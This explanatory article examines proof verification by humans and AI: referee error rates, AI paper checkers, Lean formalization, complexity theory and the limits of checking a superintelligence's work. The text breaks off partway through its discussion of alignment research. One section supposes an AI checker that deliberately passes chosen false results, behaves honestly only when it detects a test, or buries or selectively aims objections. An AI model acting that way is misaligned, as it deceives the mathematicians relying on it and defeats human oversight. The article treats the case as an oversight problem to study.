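# Superintelligent AI as a proof checker, and whether humans could check the work of a much smarter system

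## What a verifier is and who checks whom

Verification means deciding whether a claimed result is right. Usually the checker and the author have about the same ability, as when one mathematician reads another's paper. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would end that rough equality. This raises the questions of whether such a system could reliably check what people produce, including the existing mathematical literature, and whether people could check its work when none of them could have done it themselves.

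Nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Mathematics is still a good place to study both questions, because "correct" has a more precise meaning there than in medicine or public policy, and mathematicians have long accepted arguments that few of them can follow.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

The prover is the person or system that produces a result and the evidence for it. The verifier decides whether to accept the result, and may be a person, a community, a program or another AI.

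Suppose a prover claims that 2,021 is not a prime number. A verifier given only the claim has to search for a divisor, and if it tries the primes in order, it will not find one until the fourteenth, 43. If the prover adds that 2,021 is 43 × 47, the verifier can confirm the claim with a single multiplication. This pair of numbers is a certificate, meaning evidence attached to an answer that lets a verifier check it without redoing the work. The verifier does not need to know how the prover found the numbers, or to trust the prover.

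A verifier is sound if it does not accept false claims, or does so only with a small known probability. Multiplying the two numbers in full is a sound check. A prover who offers 41 and 51 fails it because their product is 2,091, not the number in the claim. A verifier that rejected every claim would be sound but useless, so a verifier should also be complete, which means it accepts true claims when the prover supports them properly.

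A lazy verifier might look only at the last digit of the product. It would accept 43 and 47, but also 41 and 51, because their product, 2,091, ends in 1 too. If wrong pairs came at random from the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about a quarter of them would pass. The share of wrong results that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate. But a prover who knew about the shortcut and wanted to cheat could get a wrong pair through every time. A verifier's error rate on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a prover who chooses mistakes it will miss, and a much cleverer prover would be good at choosing them.

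### How mathematicians accept a proof

A proof in the strict sense is a chain of statements that starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof. Each later statement follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Published proofs hardly ever look like this. Mathematicians write for one another and leave out the steps they consider routine, because a proof with every detail would be too long to take in. Readers have to fill in the missing steps, and they differ over what is obvious.

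The first reader with a duty to check is the referee, an expert whom a journal's editor asks to report on a submitted paper. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about a hundred referees' technical reports. Editors mostly ask for one technical report per paper, because reading a proof takes too much effort to duplicate. The interviewees said refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent fifty hours or six weeks on one.

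Referees spend few of those hours reading line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, check the places where errors are likely and skip whatever seems plausible. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had worked on the problem would know that the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

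Referees also generally know who wrote a paper, and they check it less closely when the author has a good record. Editors defended this to Greiffenhagen as a sensible way to ration scarce time. But the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who had seen errors in his own work go unnoticed for years, concluded that when a trusted author writes a technical argument that is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, hardly anyone checks it in detail (Bordg, 2021, *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*). Arguments from a superintelligence with a good reputation would fit this description very well.

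Referees seldom find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and at first neither the referee nor the author may know how serious it is. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, emailed Wiles questions throughout a summer. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he later found a way around. Katz had missed the flaw earlier, when he sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof.

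Mathematicians come to rely on a theorem after others have used it for years following publication. Mistakes tend to surface when somebody, often the original author, tries to build on the result or prove it another way. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the classic account of this process, describes how the community absorbs a theorem, reworks it, generalizes it and connects it to other things until its central ideas seem stable. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* formalize this custom. Before the institute will consider paying its million dollars for one of these problems, a solution must have appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must have passed, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

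Using a theorem is a strong test of it, but a mistake in a paper that nobody reads can remain there permanently. Sometimes mathematicians also fail to agree on whether a proof is correct. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. It appeared in 2021 in a journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki, after Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had argued that it was not a proof. When Greiffenhagen wrote, some mathematicians believed the proof, others thought it was flawed, and many were withholding judgement.

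Most mathematicians know most theorems only through citations, so they take them on someone else's word. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) point out in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* that a new result therefore depends on the refereeing of the papers it cites, of the papers those cite, and so on. They quote Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. Readers cannot tell how closely a referee checked a paper, because referee reports are confidential.

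### How often a wrong proof gets through

Roman Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, gives an estimate that at least a third of all mathematical publications contain errors. The figure comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, but Lamport's original claim was weaker. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), he offered it as anecdotal evidence and wrote "as many as a third", which is closer to an upper limit than a minimum.

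Lamport later explained where the figure of one third came from. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and, unlike most reviewers there, read them carefully. According to Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), 17 of Bergman's first 51 reviews reported a serious error, as did 28 of the eventual 84. In 11 of the 84 papers, about one in eight, the result itself was wrong; in the rest of the 28, the error was in the proof. Lamport had said in talks that a third of papers contained incorrect theorems, but he withdrew the statement in *Errors in Proofs* (2019). Two of the false theorems were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors, so mistakes do spread through citations, as Geist and colleagues feared.

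These are small numbers from one reader in one field, ring theory, and Lamport alone judged which mistakes were serious. He calls the data meager, but adds that he knows of no other data and no reason why other fields should differ much. The true figure for all of mathematics is unlikely to be exactly a third, but the evidence makes it hard to believe that serious errors are rare. The figure of a third is the share of accepted papers that were faulty, which differs from the referees' false acceptance rate, the share of faulty papers they accept. Calculating that rate would also require a count of the faulty papers they rejected, which Lamport's data do not include.

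Lamport's experience suggests that careful reading can miss an error even in a short proof. He once found an error in a half-page proof in John Kelley's topology textbook. Some twenty years later, he wanted a convincing false proof for a lecture and went back to Kelley's. He knew it contained an error, but he read it again and again without finding it. He then found it within minutes of starting to write the argument out in numbered, nested steps.

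### Kinds of verifier

Logicians have studied proofs as mathematical objects for a century. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, noticed that they had paid much less attention to whoever checks the proofs, and proposed developing a theory of verifiers. *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques: verifier theory and unverifiability* appeared in *Physica Scripta* in 2017. Yampolskiy defines a verifier in mathematics as an agent that can check a proof step by step from the axioms and so establish that the theorem is true, a standard that the referees Greiffenhagen describes barely meet.

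Yampolskiy's classification is long. Seven of its entries matter here:

- The human mathematician is the traditional default.
- The mathematical community judges as a whole, and in doing so discards the stray opinions of individual members.
- A mechanical verifier is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It is more patient than a person and can handle much longer proofs, but it has little grasp of what a proof is about.
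- A hybrid verifier combines other kinds, most often a mathematician with a mechanical verifier.
- An oracle verifier is hypothetical. It can consult a device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop running.
- A superintelligent verifier is one "capable of checking all decidable proofs", particularly those that a superintelligent AI constructs.
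- An axiomatically correct verifier pronounces on a theorem without disclosing its process, and people accept its correctness without justification, as they accept an axiom.

The same theorem can have a different status with different verifiers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof was written in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the volunteer communities around Lean independently verified it the next day, so MathWorld lists the problem as solved. The theorem is proved, but the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as "active" in late November because it must wait for publication, two years and general acceptance.

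The definition of the superintelligent verifier is less demanding than it sounds. "Decidable" means that some procedure always reaches the right yes or no eventually. For a proof written out completely in a standard formal language, an ordinary checking program already has such a procedure, given enough time and memory. Intelligence would help with proofs as people actually write them, where the checker has to work out what the author meant and whether the gaps can be filled. Yampolskiy also had this use in mind, suggesting that an artificially intelligent verifier could re-check every proof ever published. The definition covers only what the verifier is able to check, not whether it reports its findings honestly or how anyone less able could know.

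Yampolskiy treats axiomatic correctness as a property that a verifier may have, whatever it is made of. A superintelligence would have it as soon as people began to accept its verdicts without reasons. Yampolskiy does not recommend this, and argues that every verifier needs another to check it and that AI itself cannot be fully verified.

### Where the two questions meet

Suppose a superintelligence reads a 50-page paper and returns only the word "correct". Mathematicians who cannot see how it reached that verdict can only accept it on trust. If they ask for evidence instead, they have to check that evidence, which makes the superintelligence a prover and the humans its verifiers. The question then changes from whether it can check human work to whether humans can check its work.

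A verdict of "wrong" is easier to check than a verdict of "correct". The system can point to a false step or produce a counterexample, and a competent reader can often confirm the fault without being able to find it, much as Wiles could recognize the flaw once Katz's question had led to it. The evidence for "correct" is the whole argument with its gaps filled in. Mathematicians could therefore use such a system to find faults before they had any grounds for believing its approvals. But when it reports no faults on a page, that amounts to an approval without supporting evidence.

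## AI systems as checkers of human work

An AI system can check a human result in two ways. It can read the paper as a referee would and report whatever looks wrong, or it can translate the paper into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and find where the proof fails. Reading takes much less work and is possible in any subject, while translation is possible only for mathematical arguments. But translation exposes missing steps as well as false ones, because Lean does not fill in gaps the way a sympathetic reader does.

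Neither method needs a superintelligence. Researchers have used existing AI systems to check thousands of papers. They have measured how often the errors these systems report are real and, in fewer studies, how many errors the systems miss.

### Reading a paper for mistakes

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. One copy of the model reads a paper and lists mistakes that have a clear right or wrong answer, such as an invalid derivation or a total that does not match its table. The researchers instructed it to ignore novelty, experimental design and writing quality. A second copy reviews the list, removes what it considers false alarms and marks any mistake that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The system then suggests a correction or reports that there is no immediate fix.

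The team ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in all but 19 papers. Most were minor, and just over half were in the mathematics. One paper from 2021 included a theorem about neural networks stating that two different graphs never receive the same numerical summary, which pools the values at each graph's end nodes. The proof assumed that two graphs with equal summaries must have the same end nodes, with the same value at each. According to the checker, equal summaries show only that the two collections of values match, not which node each value belongs to.

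In another paper, the checker flagged a dataset size of 30 million entries as wrong and gave the actual size as about 0.3 million. Nothing in the paper revealed the error, and the checker could not search the internet, so the figure must have come from the model's training. A human reviewer confirmed the mistake.

To find out how many of the reports were right, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as potentially serious. They examined all 316 reported mistakes in those papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker was less reliable at judging which mistakes were serious. Among the confirmed mistakes, it had marked 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

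Counting the mistakes that a checker misses is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper. Bianchi and colleagues therefore planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average, with rates of 67% for mathematics and 56% for ordinary text. If these rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about six and a half mistakes. This estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

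Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used the same method on a wider range of systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as two commercial reviewing services. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so Litvak also deleted necessary information. The best system, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning setting on high, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

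The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful referee would ask whether they had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A text with an omission may contain no false sentences, so a reader has to know what should be there to notice what is missing. In a mathematical paper, the equivalent would be an unstated assumption or a case that the author forgot to treat.

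Litvak did not measure false alarms. In the run that caught 71 planted errors, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about fifty per paper. Many of the other comments may be correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too. A checker can therefore lower its miss rate by reporting every possible error, but this makes more work for whoever sorts through the reports.

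An AI model also matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only a sample of its output. Still, the result agrees with another study that Litvak cites, in which Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Their best setup found 71.6% of the errors.

These tests depend on people knowing the right answer, which becomes less certain as the systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Anyone who tests a superintelligent checker against answers written by people will have to expect this, and will need a way to tell the checker's mistakes from mistakes in the answers.

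### Searching for counterexamples

An expert can need days to settle a report that a step in a proof "looks suspicious." A counterexample, a specific case that meets all of a theorem's assumptions but contradicts its conclusion, is far easier to deal with. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search for counterexamples. He and four colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers without refereeing, and look for counterexamples to them. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

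The search covered 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 and 137 papers from August and September 2026:

| Outcome | Before August 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the theorem fails as literally written | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

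In the older group, almost two-thirds of the papers had a main theorem that was false as written, even if only in a trivial case the author had forgotten to exclude. Major errors were much rarer, and the share of papers with one fell from about 6% to 1.5%, which was only two papers. At the earlier rate, about eight papers would have had one, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that many authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. But over a quarter of the papers posted in August and September acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. The percentages count only the errors that the checker found, so they cannot show whether the papers had fewer errors or the checker missed more of them.

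A counterexample search can detect only false theorems, but many faulty papers give a faulty proof of a true theorem. Even a perfect search for counterexamples to the main results would have found none for 17 of the 28 papers in which Bergman found serious errors.

People can quickly confirm the mistakes that the method does find. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes in all five were real. Some of the reports were counterexamples to stated theorems. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if someone claims a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can verify this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

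One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of a theorem described certain functions incorrectly, and that the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, so the incident works as a small blind test of the AI's ability to find real mistakes. Anyone could see the mistake in the paper, but the AI's claim that the theorem still seemed to hold remained an opinion until someone wrote out a correct proof.

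Quick checking matters because an AI's counterexample can itself be wrong. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an automated search through tens of thousands of papers, in which the system wrote its own proof of each result and compared it with the author's. The search reported errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of them the recorded verdict was "both wrong", meaning the system's own attempt had also failed.

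One of these four objections concerns infinite sums of powers of x. Its example is a sum with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which is correctly given as (1 + x)/(1 − x³) but wrongly said to have unbounded gaps between its exponents. The gaps alternate between 1 and 2, so the example fails, though Euler's paper may still contain errors. Rivin gives no sample of verdicts confirmed by experts, and some of the totals are inconsistent, with over 37,000 papers in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion. The study's error rates, which range from 3.6% to 13.6% depending on the field, are therefore weak evidence about the literature. The objection to Euler is still a useful example because a reader can refute this part of it by subtracting consecutive exponents.

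### Translating a paper into Lean

The second way of checking begins by rewriting a paper in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians call this formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that authors can use on their own papers. The system first breaks the paper into separate statements and records which ones depend on which. It then checks each statement in ordinary language for ambiguities and mistakes. After that, it writes the statements in Lean and tries to prove them using Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics.

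When a statement has more than one reading, the system stops and asks the author which is right. It also presents each repair as a proposal that the author can accept, decline or redirect. Blanchet's reason is that only the author knows what a statement is supposed to mean. At the end, the author has a corrected paper, a report of the changes and Lean code linked to the statements in the paper.

If the AI cannot get a proof through Lean, that is only a hint that the paper contains a false step. The author may instead have relied on an assumption that every specialist takes for granted, or the AI may have translated the statement wrongly. Mathlib may lack the necessary background, or the AI may not be good enough to complete a correct argument.

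The AI can get stronger evidence by trying to disprove the statement. It looks for a counterexample and writes a proof in Lean that the example satisfies the assumptions and violates the conclusion. If Lean accepts this proof, the AI's Lean version of the statement is false. Someone still has to check that this version matches the author's.

Until recently, formalization was too slow for routine checking, because translating a single proof could take people months or even years, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The article reports that Gauss, an AI from the start-up Math, Inc., formalized two proofs by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators about the densest way to pack spheres in eight and 24 dimensions. Mathematicians had been working on the eight-dimensional proof and had divided it into small tasks for volunteers. For the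 24-dimensional proof, Gauss received only the paper and produced about 120,000 lines of Lean code. The company's systems can also detect and correct minor errors in the papers they translate. Some areas of mathematics could not yet be formalized, because nobody had formalized the basic concepts they use.

Formalization has also exposed mistakes in physics. Joseph Tooby-Smith reported that formalizing a widely cited paper in Lean revealed an error. The paper is about a Higgs model, a theory of how particles acquire mass.

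### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, by far the largest of these collections. It contains Lean versions of research in mathematics and computer science, most of it from arXiv. According to its records, Google's AI model Gemini 4 was one of the systems that produced these versions without human help. Published counts of the papers differ. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a news item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, gives 25,031, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a count of 27,939 made on 5 December. About 90% of the papers date from 2021 or later. DeepMind also created repositories for earlier periods, going back to before 1500, but the oldest were still empty.

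Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, accepted all the proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, and none of them uses the command that lets an author skip a step. But according to the project's website, three other things "require human verification": whether the formal statements match the papers, whether the AI stated results from other papers correctly, and whether its remarks about the papers are right.

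A modern proof often relies on large theorems from other papers that nobody has formalized yet. DeepMind calls these megatheorems and adds them as axioms, so Lean accepts them without proof. If one of them is false, or if the AI has stated it incorrectly, everything that depends on it is in doubt. The project lists these assumptions for each paper, so a reader can at least see what a proof depends on.

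According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 1,109 records are marked as having a key result refuted by the AI. That is about 4% of the collection, and by miho's account about another 75% have remarks about differences in wording or other smaller objections. The mark does not mean that a paper is wrong. Radar Digital reports DeepMind's warning that a discrepancy may come from an unstated assumption, a mathematical convention or a mistranslation. The AI may also have used an outdated version of the paper. Other AI agents reviewed the records, but the project had not contacted the papers' authors.

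The cases vary in seriousness. Several theorems in a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are, reaches its lowest value. The AI gave a counterexample in which the loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, as e⁻ˣ does when x grows. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected results. The theorems are false without that condition, and a reader who applied them to such a function would get a wrong answer, though an author might reasonably reply that the condition was obvious.

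An objection to a paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* looks more serious. According to miho, the paper claims that certain averages approach 1. The AI produced a case in which their real part stays at one half, so they cannot approach 1. The disputed claim also appears in the published version. The AI repaired this argument by another method but found further problems in the paper that it could not repair. It also objected to a computer science paper from a refereed 2026 conference. That paper adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful, but the AI reported that the new rule already followed from the old ones. If that is right, the addition achieves nothing, and three of the paper's claims are in doubt. Both objections are precise enough for a specialist to confirm or reject, but the published accounts include no response from the papers' authors.

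One author, Zeilberger (2026), responded within days after finding one of his own papers in the collection. He confirmed on the social network Mastodon that the AI had identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. He considered the mistake obvious in hindsight and suspected that the referees had read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma. The lemma was true, so a search for counterexamples would have missed the error. The AI found it because it had to supply every step of the proof.

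For now, the 1,109 refutations are best used as a list of places to look for errors, with a specific objection at each one. Nobody yet knows how many will hold up when checked, so the total is not an estimate of how many human papers are wrong. It also doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

### What a clean verdict is worth

When a checker reports no errors, it gives people nothing they can test, so the report's value depends on how often the checker misses errors. With some assumed rates, one can calculate how much doubt remains.

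Suppose that 100 of 300 papers contain a serious error, the proportion Bergman found in his field, and that the checker flags 60% of the faulty papers and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 60 faulty papers and 20 sound ones, so three-quarters of the flagged papers are faulty. Of the 220 papers it passes, 40 are faulty. A paper that passes therefore has an 18% chance of containing a serious error. That is down from 33% before the check, but few mathematicians would want to build on a theorem with that high a risk of error.

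In general, if p is the share of papers with an error, d the share of faulty papers that the checker flags and f the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake, then

chance of an error after a clean verdict = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the checker catches 99% of faulty papers and the other rates stay the same, it passes one faulty paper and 180 sound ones, so the chance of an error in a paper it passes falls to about 0.6%. Removing false alarms helps much less. If the checker catches 60% of faulty papers and never flags a sound one, that chance is still 17%. The chance also depends on how many papers are faulty to begin with. If one in eight is faulty, the share of Bergman's papers that had a wrong result, a paper that the original checker passes has a 6% chance of an error.

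The 60% in this example comes from Bianchi and colleagues, but they measured the share of individual mistakes that their checker found, not the share of faulty papers that it flagged. The 10% is an assumption, and a generous one. Their checker raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, close to one per paper, and gave a clean verdict to only 19 of 2,500 papers. A checker has to report only serious mistakes to produce clean verdicts at a useful rate, so it has to judge correctly which mistakes are serious.

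When Litvak ran the main AI models three times on the same papers, the repeated runs found no additional errors. If a checker that catches 60% of errors missed them independently on each reading, two readings would catch 84%, but a model tends to miss the same things each time. Combining different models helped considerably, though seven omissions got past all of them.

Even a 0.6% chance of a serious error can add up when a theorem depends on earlier ones. If a result depends on 20 papers, and each independently has that chance of a serious error, the chance that at least one is faulty is roughly one in ten. Not every error would affect the result, but a checker that seems almost perfect on single papers can still leave real doubt about a large body of work.

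### A checker with reasons to mislead

These calculations assume that the checker misses errors because they are hard to see. If so, its performance on a fair sample of past papers is a reasonable guide to how it will do on the next one. This no longer holds if the checker might deliberately let a false result pass. It could report every error it finds in ordinary papers and withhold the one that serves its goals. Its average would still be excellent, but would not show whether its report on the paper containing that error could be trusted.

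Suppose the stronger checker, which catches 99% of faulty papers, also has a 5% chance of deliberately passing any given paper, whatever errors it finds. Out of 100 faulty papers it now passes about six, five of them on purpose, and it passes 181 of the 200 sound ones. The chance that a paper it passes is faulty rises from 0.6% to about 3%. Once a checker is accurate enough, most of the remaining doubt is about its honesty, so making it more skilful hardly helps. Even a checker that never missed an error by accident would leave a 2.7% chance.

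The 5% is invented, and tests with planted errors cannot supply the true figure because they only show what a system reports when people have chosen the errors and know the answers. A system capable enough to recognize such a test could report everything it found there and behave differently elsewhere. The verifier who looked only at the last digit of a product also let some mistakes through, but here the checker would be choosing which ones.

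A counterexample does not have this weakness, because a number that violates a claimed theorem disproves it regardless of who found the number or why. A dishonest checker could still do harm with true objections, such as by reporting errors only in the work of people it wanted to discredit, or by hiding one important objection among hundreds of trivial ones. But it could not make a true theorem fail a test that mathematicians carried out properly themselves.

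An approval is equally independent of the checker's motives only if the checker supplies a proof. Castillo-Ramirez likewise warns that an AI's failure to find mistakes is far from being a Lean certificate. A mathematician who distrusts Gemini can still check a formal proof from DeepMind's collection by running it through Lean again, inspecting the megatheorems it assumes and comparing the formal statement with the one in the paper. These checks don't depend on how often Gemini is right or on its motives.

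## When checking is easier than finding

A counterexample or a formal proof can convince people who distrust its source, because they can check it themselves with little effort. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, precisely describes which claims come with evidence like this. The description starts with a class of problems called NP.

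### Problems with short certificates

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem belongs to NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is no. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the instance. Multiplication is quick in this sense because doubling the number of digits makes the schoolbook method take only about four times as long.

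Whether a number has a divisor below some limit is an NP question, and the divisor is the certificate. RSA-896, a 270-digit number, shows how large the gap between finding and checking can be. It comes from a public challenge that tests the security of RSA encryption, which anyone able to factor the numbers in its keys could break. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it, using Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years. Up to 2,048 GPUs took part, according to the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

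*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors in full, and each has 135 digits. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method to check them takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and some additions, which a laptop finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. A reader can check the last three digits with a pencil. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and the number RSA-896 also ends in 391.

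The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors widens as the numbers grow. Many RSA keys in use today have 617 digits. By a rough extrapolation in *Is RSA broken?*, factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much computing as factoring RSA-896, but checking the factors would take only about five times as much as checking those of RSA-896.

Finding can also become easier. RSA-250, the record until 2026, is twenty digits shorter than RSA-896. Factoring it took roughly 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, so a much faster method may exist.

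The same uncertainty applies to NP as a whole. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most experts believe that NP contains questions outside P, but no one had proved this as of December 2026. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is an NP question, with the proof as its certificate. If P and NP were equal, and the method for answering NP questions were fast in practice, finding such a proof would be little harder than checking it.

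On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture compares two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas have a huge number of terms. The determinant has a shortcut, but the new proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound from Anthropic's proof, which Lean has checked. For a table with n rows, the number of operations needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

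Each term of the permanent is easy to compute, so this is a proven case in which a sum of easy terms is hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded the problem as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the result does not settle P versus NP, and even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring may be one of the easier problems in NP.

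### Where short certificates run out

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can leave its depot, visit 20 towns and return within 1,000 kilometres. If it can, a route that short proves it, and anyone can check the route by adding up the distances. If it can't, every possible route is too long, and there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. Checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 39 years. Better methods rule out large groups of routes at once and can handle 20 towns easily, but nobody knows of a kind of proof that stays short for every "no" answer as the number of towns grows.

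Some negative answers do have short proofs. If all the stops are at least 50 kilometres from each other, the van's 21 legs add up to at least 1,050 kilometres, so no route can meet the limit. Once a quick test confirms that both factors of RSA-896 are prime, they also prove that it has no divisor above 1 with fewer than 135 digits.

Calling a plan the best possible implies that no better plan exists. Measuring a route can confirm that it is 940 kilometres long, but not that there is no shorter one. People could therefore confirm that a superintelligence's plan scores well by some agreed measure and still have to trust its claim that no other plan would score better.

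The evidence can grow much faster when an opponent is involved. If White can checkmate at once in a game of chess, the certificate is a single move. If White needs two moves, the certificate has to include the first move and an answer to every reply by Black. With 30 possible replies, that makes 31 moves. For a win in three, Black has 30 replies to each of those 30 answers, which adds 900 moves and brings the total to 931. In general, if Black has r replies each time and White needs n moves, the certificate contains

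1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ moves.

If the opponent has 30 possible replies to each move, a certificate for a win in ten moves must cover about 20 trillion lines of play. Each additional move multiplies that number by 30, whereas adding a town to a delivery route lengthens its certificate by one stop. Some lines lead to the same position, which shortens the list, but in general the list still grows too fast to write down.

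Complexity theorists classify claims by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". Claims with a fixed number of alternations belong to the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP near the bottom. If the number can grow with the length of the game, the claims belong to PSPACE, a class thought to be larger, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that these classes differ.

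Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* (2006) retells a story about a man who claims that nobody can beat him when he plays White. A bystander objects that the crowd could lose to him every day for a century and still not know whether some untried sequence of moves would win. A written proof would be too long to read, but the crowd could expose a false claim by asking a few random questions, each building on the last answer. This method is called an interactive proof.

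Sometimes a rule can replace the list of replies. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win, although the opponent has about 847 billion sequences of moves. Whatever the first player removes, the second removes enough to bring the round's total to four, and so takes the last stone in the 25th round. A superintelligence might find patterns like this in much harder problems, and people could then check its claims easily. But some true claims may have no such pattern.

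### Is verification easier than generation?

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how many tasks resemble factoring. Some hope to hand much of their own research to AI systems, which would work only if people can judge the results.

In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. If an AI system points to a faulty line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug far more easily than find it. Leike extended the claim to academic research, including alignment research. He conceded some exceptions, such as signatures, because signing one's name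 is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

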